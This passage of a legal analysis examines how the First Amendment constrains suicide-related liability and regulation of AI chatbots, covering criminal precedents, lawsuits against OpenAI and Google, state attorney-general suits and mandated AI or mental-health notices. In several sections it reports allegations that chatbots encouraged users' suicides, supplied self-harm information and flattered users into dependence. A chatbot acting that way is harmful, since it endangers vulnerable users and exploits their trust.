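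Minnesota therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny. The court agreed that preserving life is a compelling interest and upheld the ban on assisting. It read "assist" to mean giving a particular person what they need to commit suicide, which can include instructions. But it struck down the bans on advising and encouraging because those words also cover speech that only offers support and has no direct causal link to a death. The court considered speech in favor of suicide, "however distasteful," a viewpoint on a matter of public concern.

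A dissenting justice thought assistance should require more than words, since otherwise the state might prosecute people for publishing books that describe suicides. The majority answered that the law covers only speech aimed at an individual.

On remand, the trial judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the first conviction and reversed the second for lack of evidence. He had described a method to Drybrough, whereas Kajouji had followed her own plan despite his efforts to change it.

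Minnesota later used the narrowed law against Final Exit Network, a group that advises people who want to end their lives. According to Midpage's *State of Minnesota v. Final Exit*, the judge told the jury that words could count as assistance if they enabled a particular person's suicide, but that expressing moral views or offering general comfort could not. The jury convicted the group.

A chatbot's reply always goes to one user, so an operator cannot rely on the majority's answer about books. But speaking to one person is not enough for a conviction. Melchert-Dinkel aimed his encouragement at two people he knew to be suicidal, and that encouragement could not support a conviction. Leaving intent aside, a chatbot that gave instructions to the adult in the late-night example would be doing what Minnesota may punish. If it agreed that life is not worth living, that would be encouragement at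 most.

The decision left open whether encouraging suicide belongs to a historically unprotected category of speech, because Minnesota had not argued that it does. Justice Gorsuch raised a version of that argument at the hearing in *Chiles*, and a state could now try it.

### Coercion in Commonwealth v. Carter

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts reached a different result in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself at 18. At first she urged him to get professional help, but later she helped him plan his suicide, scolded him for delaying and told him his family would accept his death.

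The trial judge found these text messages reckless but did not think they had caused the death. He convicted her of involuntary manslaughter because, after Roy broke off his attempt on the last night, she ordered him by phone to go back.

Massachusetts defines involuntary manslaughter as causing a death through wanton or reckless conduct. Carter argued that the state had convicted her for words alone. The court answered that it was punishing "reckless or wanton words causing death" (quoted in Universal Hub). It reasoned that manslaughter law does not refer to speech and that Carter's words were integral to a crime. It added that the conviction would survive strict scrutiny because she had preyed on the known weaknesses of a mentally ill teenager until she overcame his will.

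Carter's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The *Michelle Carter Petition* (2019) argued that the decision directly conflicted with *Melchert-Dinkel*. The justices declined to hear it in January 2020, and both decisions still stand.

The first part of the Massachusetts reasoning looks weaker after *Chiles*, because a general law can still face close scrutiny when words trigger it. That part is also circular in the way the Minnesota court criticized, since Carter's crime consisted of the words that were supposedly integral to it. The alternative ground is stronger, because a rule that covers only coercing a vulnerable person into suicide leaves people free to defend assisted dying in public or discuss it honestly with a friend.

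The Minnesota court drew the line at enabling a death and the Massachusetts court at coercion, but both required a close connection between particular words and a particular death. *Carter* can help families suing chatbot companies because recklessness was enough for a conviction, but the judge's treatment of the text messages may hurt their case. If weeks of encouragement did not cause Roy's death, a company can argue that months of gloomy conversation did not cause a user's death either, and demand that the family identify the exchange that did.

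### Songs, books and the Brandenburg test

A civil claim is easier to prove than a crime. A family that sues for negligence has to show only that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the death. If that were enough to make someone liable for speech, a jury could make a novelist pay damages because one reader in a million imitated a character. Volokh, quoted by Bloomberg Government, gave the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, which portrays teenage suicide romantically. He does not think a jury should be able to call that unreasonable.

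Courts have often used the incitement test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) to protect defendants from such verdicts. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader over a speech that threatened revenge on the government. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it protected an antiwar demonstrator who had said that the crowd would take the street later, because he was not calling for imminent action.

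*McCollum v. CBS* (1988) applied this test to suicide. A 19-year-old killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, and his parents sued Osbourne and CBS, the record company. A California appeals court threw out the case, holding that the parents would have to show that the music was meant to bring about listeners' imminent suicide and was likely to do so. The court found no such purpose and thought no rational listener would take a lyric as an order. It also held that the defendants owed the young man no duty of care, because they could not reasonably have foreseen his death.

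*McCollum* treated suicide as something a speaker could incite. The Minnesota court disagreed in *Melchert-Dinkel* because suicide is not "lawless action." On that view, a state cannot rely on *Brandenburg* to punish someone for urging suicide, however deliberate and immediate the urging.

Another passage in *McCollum* should worry chatbot companies. The parents cited *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station offered prizes to listeners who found its disc jockey as he drove around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld damages against the station. The *McCollum* judges distinguished that case because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and had no "dynamic interaction" with any particular listener.

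A chatbot interacts dynamically with every user. It writes each reply for one person, often after that person has described a crisis, and can do so minutes before a death. California trial judges must follow both *McCollum* and *Weirum*, so the distinction between them matters to the many suits against OpenAI in that state's courts. A company could reply that the disc jockey chose to urge his listeners on, while nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words.

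In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the court refused to treat the mushroom guide as a product and held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. But the judges remarked that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product. That remark helps a family more if the chatbot broke its operator's own safety rules than if it worked as the operator intended.

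### Instructions and intent in Rice v. Paladin

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows what it can take for such a plaintiff to overcome a First Amendment defense. Paladin published a manual for contract killers. A man hired to commit murder followed much of its advice and killed a woman, her disabled son and his nurse. Their relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

The Fourth Circuit let the suit go forward, holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not intentional, detailed help with a crime. The case was unusual because Paladin had conceded, for its summary judgment motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. Paladin settled before trial.

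A family could cite *Rice* if a chatbot gave a user instructions for suicide. But OpenAI has made no concession like Paladin's, and suicide, unlike murder, is not a crime everywhere. The family would have to argue that the chatbot's operator assisted a suicide, and assisting is usually a crime only when it is deliberate.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people he loved, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm, but that the system never ended a conversation.

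OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer that November, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI could use the figure as evidence that it built a safeguard that worked as designed, while the plaintiffs could use it as evidence that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and that referrals alone did not prevent the death.

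In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The motion requesting the order listed eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves, as summarized in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

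Four of the eight suits also claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. They rely on a California law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. This claim looks difficult to win. The law contains the same two verbs, "advise" and "encourage," that were struck down in Minnesota, although the Minnesota ruling does not bind California. The *McCollum* court also held that the California law requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide. A family would have to show that a company had that kind of intent even though its chatbot repeatedly told the user to get help.

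Google faces similar suits. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges that the Gemini chatbot coached his son to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had said it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

The companies also invoke the First Amendment. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies said the amendment bars "regulation via tort law" (quoted in Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*). Judge Conway let that case proceed without deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech. In June 2026, plaintiffs suing Google over a Gemini user's suicide told a federal judge that the chatbot's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026).

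A judge can also rule for a family in such a case without addressing free speech. *Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to pause the federal suit and wait for a related state case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg doubted the state case would settle everything, since that case centers on the mother's death and the federal one on the son's suicide.

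Internet companies usually have another defense in Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that the law does not cover ChatGPT's output because OpenAI is the publisher. If OpenAI claims the output as its own expression under the First Amendment, it will also be harder for the company to argue under Section 230 that the words came from somebody else.

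### Suits by state attorneys general

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Rinkerman (2026) calls it the first such suit by a state. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they filed separately, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

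The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and others that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The complaints cite examples in which the chatbot allegedly promoted or assisted suicide, failed to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice, or encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

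The deception claim is the safest part of these suits under the First Amendment because, like a ban on calling a chatbot a therapist, it concerns what the company said about its product. The states would use the conversations only as evidence that the safety claims were false. The states also attack the phrase "trustworthy and reliable," but OpenAI could argue that such phrases are ordinary sales talk that nobody treats as a promise.

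A claim that ChatGPT failed to discourage suicide is much harder to separate from speech. If a state can fine OpenAI because its chatbot did not argue against suicide, the state is requiring the company to take a side. State consumer protection laws also often allow penalties without proof that anyone was injured, which makes such a claim more like the licensing board's power in *Chiles* than the malpractice suits Gorsuch contrasted with it.

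### Whether suing over design avoids the speech problem

Lawyers for the families say they are suing over a product's design, including a memory that carries personal details from one conversation to the next, flattery that keeps people talking, and missing safeguards. The companies reply that a design can hurt a user only through what the chatbot writes. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* adds that courts have barred similar suits against other media for decades.

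A court might sort such claims by examining each alleged defect separately. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California who oversees many suits accusing social media companies of addicting children, did this in November 2023. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and over accounts that were hard to delete. She held that the First Amendment barred a claim over the timing of notifications about the platforms' own content, even though the plaintiffs called it a design defect.

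Storing a user's words in a chatbot's memory looks like conduct, because the software does it the same way whatever the words are about. A family could complain without much difficulty that nobody could turn the memory off. A claim that the chatbot used what it remembered to deepen the user's despair would be harder to make, because the jury would have to read the replies and find fault with their content.

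Flattery is the weakest basis for a design claim. A chatbot flatters by agreeing and praising, so a rule against too much flattery restricts what it may say. Volokh told Bloomberg Government that most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative. The families can reasonably respond that OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models in April 2025 because the update had made the model too flattering, which suggests that the flattery was not a message the company wanted to convey. But that answers only the argument about the developer's expression, and users may still have a right to hear a chatbot agree with them.

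The claim about missing safeguards covers several complaints that courts should treat differently. A working parental control, like the age check in *Garcia*, has little to do with the content of any reply. A system that alerts someone when a user is in danger depends on what the user says, but it does not change what the chatbot may write. A complaint that the chatbot should have offered a hotline sooner, or refused to continue, is an objection to what the chatbot said or to its replying at all.

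A useful test is whether the family could prove its case without asking the jury to disapprove of what the chatbot said. In most suicide cases, the family could prove a defect this way, but not that the defect caused the death. The Raines, for example, could show that OpenAI's system flagged messages and did nothing, but they would need to rely on what was said in the conversation to explain how continuing it led to their son's death. OpenAI's defense also relies on what the chatbot said, since it cites the 100 referrals.

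The design argument therefore reduces the First Amendment problem but doesn't remove it. The argument works best for claims about age, parental control and failure to alert anyone. If the alleged defect is that the chatbot said something terrible, it works badly unless a court decides that the chatbot's output is not speech.

### How much fault a court might require

Even if a chatbot's output is speech, a judge has options between complete immunity and ordinary negligence. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech does not mean the Constitution protects it, since it may also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. Where speech outside such categories causes harm, courts have sometimes allowed damages but required proof of greater fault than negligence, as *New York Times v. Sullivan* did for defamation of public officials.

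Strict product liability is probably the most vulnerable theory, because it lets a plaintiff win without proving that the company was careless. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction under a law that punished selling obscene books even if the seller did not know what was in them. The justices feared that booksellers would sell only what they had inspected. A chatbot operator cannot read every reply, and one that faced strict liability for bad replies might stop its chatbot from discussing sadness at all, even with the adult in the late-night example.

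A requirement of recklessness would fit the precedents better. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to convict someone of making threats. In that context, recklessness means that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening. The court in *Carter* applied a similar standard of fault. A chatbot has no state of mind that courts recognize, so a family would have to prove what people at the company knew. The family might show that employees had seen the model encourage suicidal users in tests and released it anyway, or that they knew the monitoring system did nothing about serious warnings.

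That standard gives companies a reason not to look for signs of suicide, because looking creates evidence of what they knew and not looking lets them claim ignorance. OpenAI made that kind of claim in the suit over the Florida State University shooting. The widow's complaint says that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A statute that requires every operator to monitor for danger would make ignorance a less attractive defense.

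### Damages, advance duties and court orders

Awarding damages after a death is in one respect easier to defend under the First Amendment than imposing a duty by statute, because the family must prove, as in a malpractice suit, that particular replies injured a particular person. A statute applies to every conversation it covers, including the great majority in which nobody is hurt.

But a damages rule can also discourage more speech than a statute does. An operator knows exactly how to comply with a duty to display a hotline number, and can let the conversation continue. It learns what a duty to act "reasonably" required only when a jury decides, perhaps years later in a suit by a grieving family, so the easiest way to protect itself is to have the chatbot avoid the subject. A clear and modest duty may therefore discourage less speech than a vague threat of liability, even though the duty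 applies before any harm.

Some suits combine tort claims with claims under a chatbot law. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a case filed on November 4 over a 13-year-old girl who used Gemini on a school laptop. Her lawyers allege that the chatbot diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. They claim defective design, negligence and a violation of California's companion chatbot law. If that law covers Gemini, a court can judge Google's conduct against a duty the legislature set in advance.

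A court order that governs a company's future conduct is closer to a statute than to an award of damages. In its suit, Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Although the lawsuit is about past harm, such an order would govern millions of future conversations, including those of people who had never been in danger.

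In some ways a court order needs more justification than a statute. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside an abortion clinic, the Supreme Court held that even a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. The Court noted that injunctions carry a greater risk of censorship and discriminatory use than general laws, because a legislature has to impose its rules on everyone. Courts are also very suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech in advance.

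Florida's request to keep all minors off ChatGPT would have trouble meeting the *Madsen* standard, because a ban would also stop teenagers from getting help with algebra. If the third party could block a model because it disliked the model's answers, the guardrail request would resemble a licensing system for speech. An order to fix an age check that the court had found defective would be much easier to defend.

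A San Francisco case from April 2026 shows how narrow a safeguard can be. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. The company had already suspended his account, and the judge ordered it to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order also cut him off from lawful conversations, which he might object to, but it was based on evidence about one person and did not dictate what ChatGPT says to anyone else.

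## Notices and warnings: from "this is an AI" to mental-health labels

A state can also require a chatbot's operator to display certain words alongside its replies, without regulating the replies themselves. The words may state a fact about the product, such as "you are talking to an AI," or a judgment about its risks, such as "this chatbot may harm your mental health." Courts will probably uphold most factual notices. Mental health warnings are much harder to defend, judging by recent lawsuits over similar labels on social media.

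### AI notices in California and New York

As enacted, California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires different notices for adults and minors. An operator must clearly notify adults that a companion chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is interacting with AI. During continuing conversations, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

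New York's companion chatbot law requires operators to tell users of all ages, clearly and in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. This applies whether or not anyone would be fooled. The operator must give the notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

An adult who talked to a companion chatbot for four hours would therefore normally get two notices in New York and might get none in California. The adult in the late-night example already knows that the assistant is software, so California probably wouldn't require its notice even if SB 243 covered the assistant.

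### Whether Zauderer covers more than deception

The Supreme Court applied the *Zauderer* test again in *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), to a rule that required certain advertisers of debt relief to mention bankruptcy. The disclosures in both cases were meant to keep consumers from being misled, and the Court has never used the test to uphold a disclosure requirement for any other purpose.

Some judges and many companies conclude that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that prevent deception. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position. Most appeals courts that have considered the question also apply *Zauderer* to disclosures that serve health or other public purposes. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld labels showing where meat came from, although the government did not defend them as a way to prevent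 deception.

Judge Bernal was more cautious in xAI's challenge to California's training-data law. He suggested that the disclosures were probably factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to apply *Zauderer* because he thought the case was too far removed from misleading advertising.

An AI notice can satisfy even the narrow reading because it is meant to keep people from thinking they are talking to a human. California's notice for adults fits especially well because it applies only when someone might make that mistake. A mental health warning fits the narrow reading only if the state can show that companies have misled people about safety.

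### What "uncontroversial" means after NIFLA

*Zauderer* also requires a disclosure to be uncontroversial. The clinic notice in *NIFLA* was accurate but failed this requirement. *NIFLA* left lower courts to decide whether a statement is controversial because of its subject, because people dispute its truth, or both.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) helps states defend laws that require notices. Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra might exceed federal guidelines for exposure to radio-frequency radiation. CTIA, a trade group for the wireless industry, argued that the notice falsely implied that phones were dangerous. The court upheld the notice because it accurately described federal guidelines and did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. A trial judge later blocked the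 ordinance because it conflicted with federal regulation.

The same court has been less willing to uphold cancer warnings. *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023) concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. California required a warning because a World Health Organization agency had classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. The state proposed a longer warning that described both positions, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it too because its overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe. In 2022 the court had upheld an order blocking new lawsuits over missing cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in foods such as french fries. Scientists disagree about whether the amounts in food cause cancer in people.

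Cigarette warnings hold up better in court because the evidence that smoking is harmful is so strong. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit upheld federal warnings that combine text with graphic pictures of the effects of smoking. Tobacco companies argued that the pictures were meant to provoke emotion, but the court held that an upsetting picture can still be factual.

That same month, the Fifth Circuit rejected health warnings that Texas required on pornographic websites, including a claim that pornography harms brain development. It held that a statement is uncontroversial only if no one can dispute its truth in good faith and it is not integral to a live political or moral debate. The Texas warnings failed even though the court considered them commercial speech. The Supreme Court later reviewed a separate part of the law, on age checks.

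The most useful precedent for a state that wants to require notices about suicide is *Maryland Shall Issue v. Anne Arundel County* (2024). The Fourth Circuit upheld a county rule that made gun dealers hand out pamphlets on subjects including suicide prevention. The dealers argued that the pamphlets blamed guns for suicide, but the court found that the pamphlets only identified access to a gun as a risk factor, which the evidence supported.

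These cases suggest that careful wording helps a state but isn't always enough. Berkeley and the Maryland county won with modest statements. California's glyphosate warning was also modest, at least in its longer version, but it still steered consumers toward a conclusion that most regulators rejected.

### The Colorado injunction

Social media labels are the closest current test of how courts would treat a mental health warning on a chatbot. Colorado's 2024 law requires large platforms to give users under 18 information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. Research or a state collection of resources must support the information. A platform can either design its own notice that follows state standards or show a pop-up when a minor has spent an hour on the platform in a day or is using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up must reappear at least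 every 30 minutes. NetChoice objected that the law would interrupt a 17-year-old watching lectures on YouTube, the Denver Gazette reported.

*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Judge William Martínez, 2025) blocked the law on November 6, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. Martínez's most important finding was that the notice was not commercial speech, so *Zauderer* did not apply. Colorado had argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, because the company provides a service in exchange for attention and data. Martínez looked instead at the words the state required, which did not advertise anything or refer to a particular product, and which the companies had no economic reason to display. In his view, the law made platforms give opinions on matters of social, political and scientific concern.

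Platforms' freedom to choose their own words made no difference, because they still had to convey Colorado's belief that heavy use is risky. The facial challenge could also go ahead despite *Moody*, since every platform had the same duty.

Martínez therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people, but he thought the state could inform them itself or offer companies incentives to display warnings voluntarily. The same law had already set up an educational resource bank. Colorado answered that lessons at school are no substitute for a notice on the platform. Martínez replied that the state had offered no evidence that the notice would work better, and that a small gain would not be enough anyway.

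Martínez's reasoning about commercial speech is too broad. Few safety warnings advertise anything, and companies seldom profit from displaying them, so the same reasoning could exclude cigarette warnings from commercial speech. He took his factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about whether a condom maker's own mailings were commercial speech, and they fit awkwardly when the state dictates the message. He was more persuasive when he emphasized that platforms publish speech and that the required message concerned a contested effect of using them.

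Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit, arguing in its brief that the law required only "factual, research-based information" about the companies' own products (quoted in MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). Forty-three states and the District of Columbia supported Colorado, arguing that the law would survive even strict scrutiny (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026). CDT and other groups answered that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (quoted in MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026).

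Colorado dropped its appeal on December 2, 2026, so the Tenth Circuit will not settle the argument. The injunction remains in force. The source is WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting NetChoice. The notice gives no reason for the state's decision.

### Minnesota's defense of its label

Minnesota's law requires adults and minors to acknowledge a mental health warning, written by the state health department, each time they sign in to a social media platform. In its amended complaint, NetChoice (2026) points out that the state has already issued two very different versions, which makes the message look less like a settled fact.

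The state's fullest answer is the Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July. The state argues that signing in is a commercial transaction because platforms' terms of service give users access in exchange for data and exposure to advertising. On this view, the label resembles the Maryland pamphlets, which buyers received at the point of sale. The state also claims that *Moody* treated the Florida and Texas laws as regulating commercial speech. That reading is strained, since the Supreme Court called the curation of posts expressive and cited *Zauderer* only when discussing separate disclosure rules.

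Minnesota's better argument is that the label's phrase "some studies have shown" reports only a correlation between social media and poor mental health. The state concedes that studies have not "definitively proven" that one causes the other, but it argues that the correlation is well established and uncontroversial, even if causation may be controversial.

The brief also tries to satisfy judges who would apply *Zauderer* only to disclosures that correct deception. It contrasts companies' public assurances with their internal research, including a Meta study that reportedly found lower depression and anxiety among people who stopped using Facebook for a week. If the companies have led users to believe their platforms are harmless, a warning could correct that impression.

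Finally, Minnesota says that the burden is light. The law does not set the label's size or font, the label disappears once the user acknowledges it, and platforms may add their own message as long as it does not obscure the state's. The brief contrasts this with *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a warning that had to fill at least 20 percent of certain soda advertisements, a size that the city's expert had said could be halved and still be enough.

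These arguments are reasonable but may not be enough. Someone who sees a label at every sign-in will probably take it to mean that the platform is harmful, whatever its wording about studies. The Ninth Circuit objected to the glyphosate warning for the same reason, although its decisions do not bind a judge in Minnesota. Also, much of the evidence in the brief concerns teenagers, which makes it harder to justify warning adults.

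SAVE, a Minnesota-based suicide prevention group, supports the law and condemned the lawsuit, according to MPR News. NetChoice opposed the state's motion to dismiss, arguing that the law turns companies into "mouthpieces," as quoted in Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. Judge Nancy Brasel had apparently not ruled by early December.

### The new suits in California and New York

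NetChoice has since challenged similar laws in two larger states. California's AB 56, passed in 2025, requires platforms to show children and teenagers a periodic warning. The warning acknowledges that social media may benefit some young users but associates it with significant mental health harms and says it "has not been proven safe," according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). NetChoice's suit, filed in October 2026, accuses California of using concern about mental health as a back door to regulating speech, according to Bilyk's *No 1st Amend exception for CA* (2026).

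California has a difficult case because the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind its federal trial judges. The state can cite *CTIA* and argue that the label accurately describes the evidence, including the benefits. NetChoice can answer that California's glyphosate warning failed even though it presented both sides. The outcome may depend largely on whether the evidence about social media is stronger than the evidence about glyphosate.

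The New York suit followed on November 13. The state's law, S4505, covers platforms with potentially addictive features and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Platforms must show the warnings by default unless they reasonably determine that a user is over 17 (*Tech group challenges New York's social media warning law*, 2026). Adults whose ages a platform has not determined could therefore see them too. NetChoice argues that making users view the warnings also blocks their access to protected speech (Mion, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*, 2026).

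New York can rely on more favorable precedents. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit treated a neutral requirement that social networks disclose their content moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech. It had earlier upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. But moderation policies and calorie counts are facts about a company's own service or food, while a warning that the service may damage a teenager's mental health makes a broader and more disputed claim. Apparently no court had ruled in either the California or the New York suit by early December.

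### Whether an AI notice is safe

The notice "You are talking to an AI" is plainly factual. It describes the operator's own product, nobody seriously disputes it, and it takes one line. If *Zauderer* applies, the notice should easily survive review.

The main risk is that a judge might follow Martínez and decide that the notice is not commercial speech. It names a particular product, unlike Colorado's warning, but it is not an advertisement, and a companion app may have no economic reason to display it. Strict scrutiny would then be the default, though the notice might survive it. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities, but added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. The Court accepted that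 short disclosure even though the fundraisers' speech was fully protected. An AI notice similarly discloses what users are dealing with, without including an opinion about it.

Other statements required by California's law are less secure. "Take a break" is advice rather than pure fact, although it is mild and goes only to known minors. The notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors is a judgment about the product. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit blocked an Illinois law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games because the sticker reflected the state's opinion of the games. California's wording is more cautious, and "may" and "some" make it hard to call false. I would still expect an operator to challenge this notice before the AI notice.

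A state could also make a safe notice easier to challenge in court by adding too much to it. "This chatbot is not human" is a fact. Adding "This chatbot cannot care about you" may be good advice for a lonely user, but it disparages the product, and people can dispute whether it is true because they disagree about what caring means.

A general warning that chatbots harm mental health would be harder to defend on free speech grounds than the social media labels. An operator could cite the improvements in the Therabot trial as good-faith evidence against such a sweeping warning, although they do not show that a companion app is safe. A state would have a stronger case for a narrower warning about a particular kind of product and a risk that researchers had measured.

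### Repeating the notice during an intimate conversation

Repeating the notice can make it more burdensome, though no less factual. A reminder every three hours is a small interruption in most conversations. It is much less frequent than Colorado's half-hourly pop-up, and it does not keep an operator from conveying its own message. Operators will have trouble showing that such a reminder is unduly burdensome under *Zauderer*.

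Their argument is stronger when the interruption changes the conversation. Suppose the adult in the late-night example has been writing for three hours and is about to describe a plan for suicide. A full-screen notice that requires a click could cut that disclosure short. On a companion app, a notice spoken in the character's voice would also alter a fiction that the user knowingly chose. A small label that stays on the screen would convey the same fact without either problem. Under *Central Hudson*, a court could ask why the state needed anything more intrusive. New York's law gives operators considerable freedom here, since it accepts written notices and does not require a pause.

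We have little direct evidence about whether reminders that a chatbot is an AI help or hurt people in distress. The Therabot participants formed a strong bond with a program they knew was software, so knowing this does not prevent attachment. In the Gavalas case, Google says Gemini told the user it was an AI, but he still died. One death cannot show whether reminders help other people, but it is a reason not to treat them as a crisis response.

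A reminder could plausibly help someone who has begun to believe a character is real, but it could also feel like a rejection to someone who has confided in a chatbot because no human was available. Under *Zauderer*, a state can probably defend an occasional notice without resolving whether reminders help or harm, because telling people what they are talking to is a sufficient purpose. If the state required a reminder every ten minutes to reduce dependence or prevent suicide, it would need evidence that the extra interruptions did more good than harm.

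## Crisis protocols and referrals: California's SB 243 and New York's companion law

California and New York also require operators to maintain a crisis protocol, because telling users that a chatbot is software does little for someone who is thinking about suicide. The two laws differ on a point that could decide a First Amendment case, though summaries make them sound nearly identical. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address signs of suicidal thinking. California requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide content, which could keep lawful speech from an adult who wants to hear it.

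### What the two statutes require

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) with New York's law, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces in full.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Chatbots covered | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Those designed to simulate a sustained human relationship |
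| Protocol | Must aim to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Crisis referral | If the user expresses suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | On detecting such expressions |
| Publication | Details on the operator's website | Not required |
| Enforcement | Suits by injured users for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Suits by the attorney general for an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |

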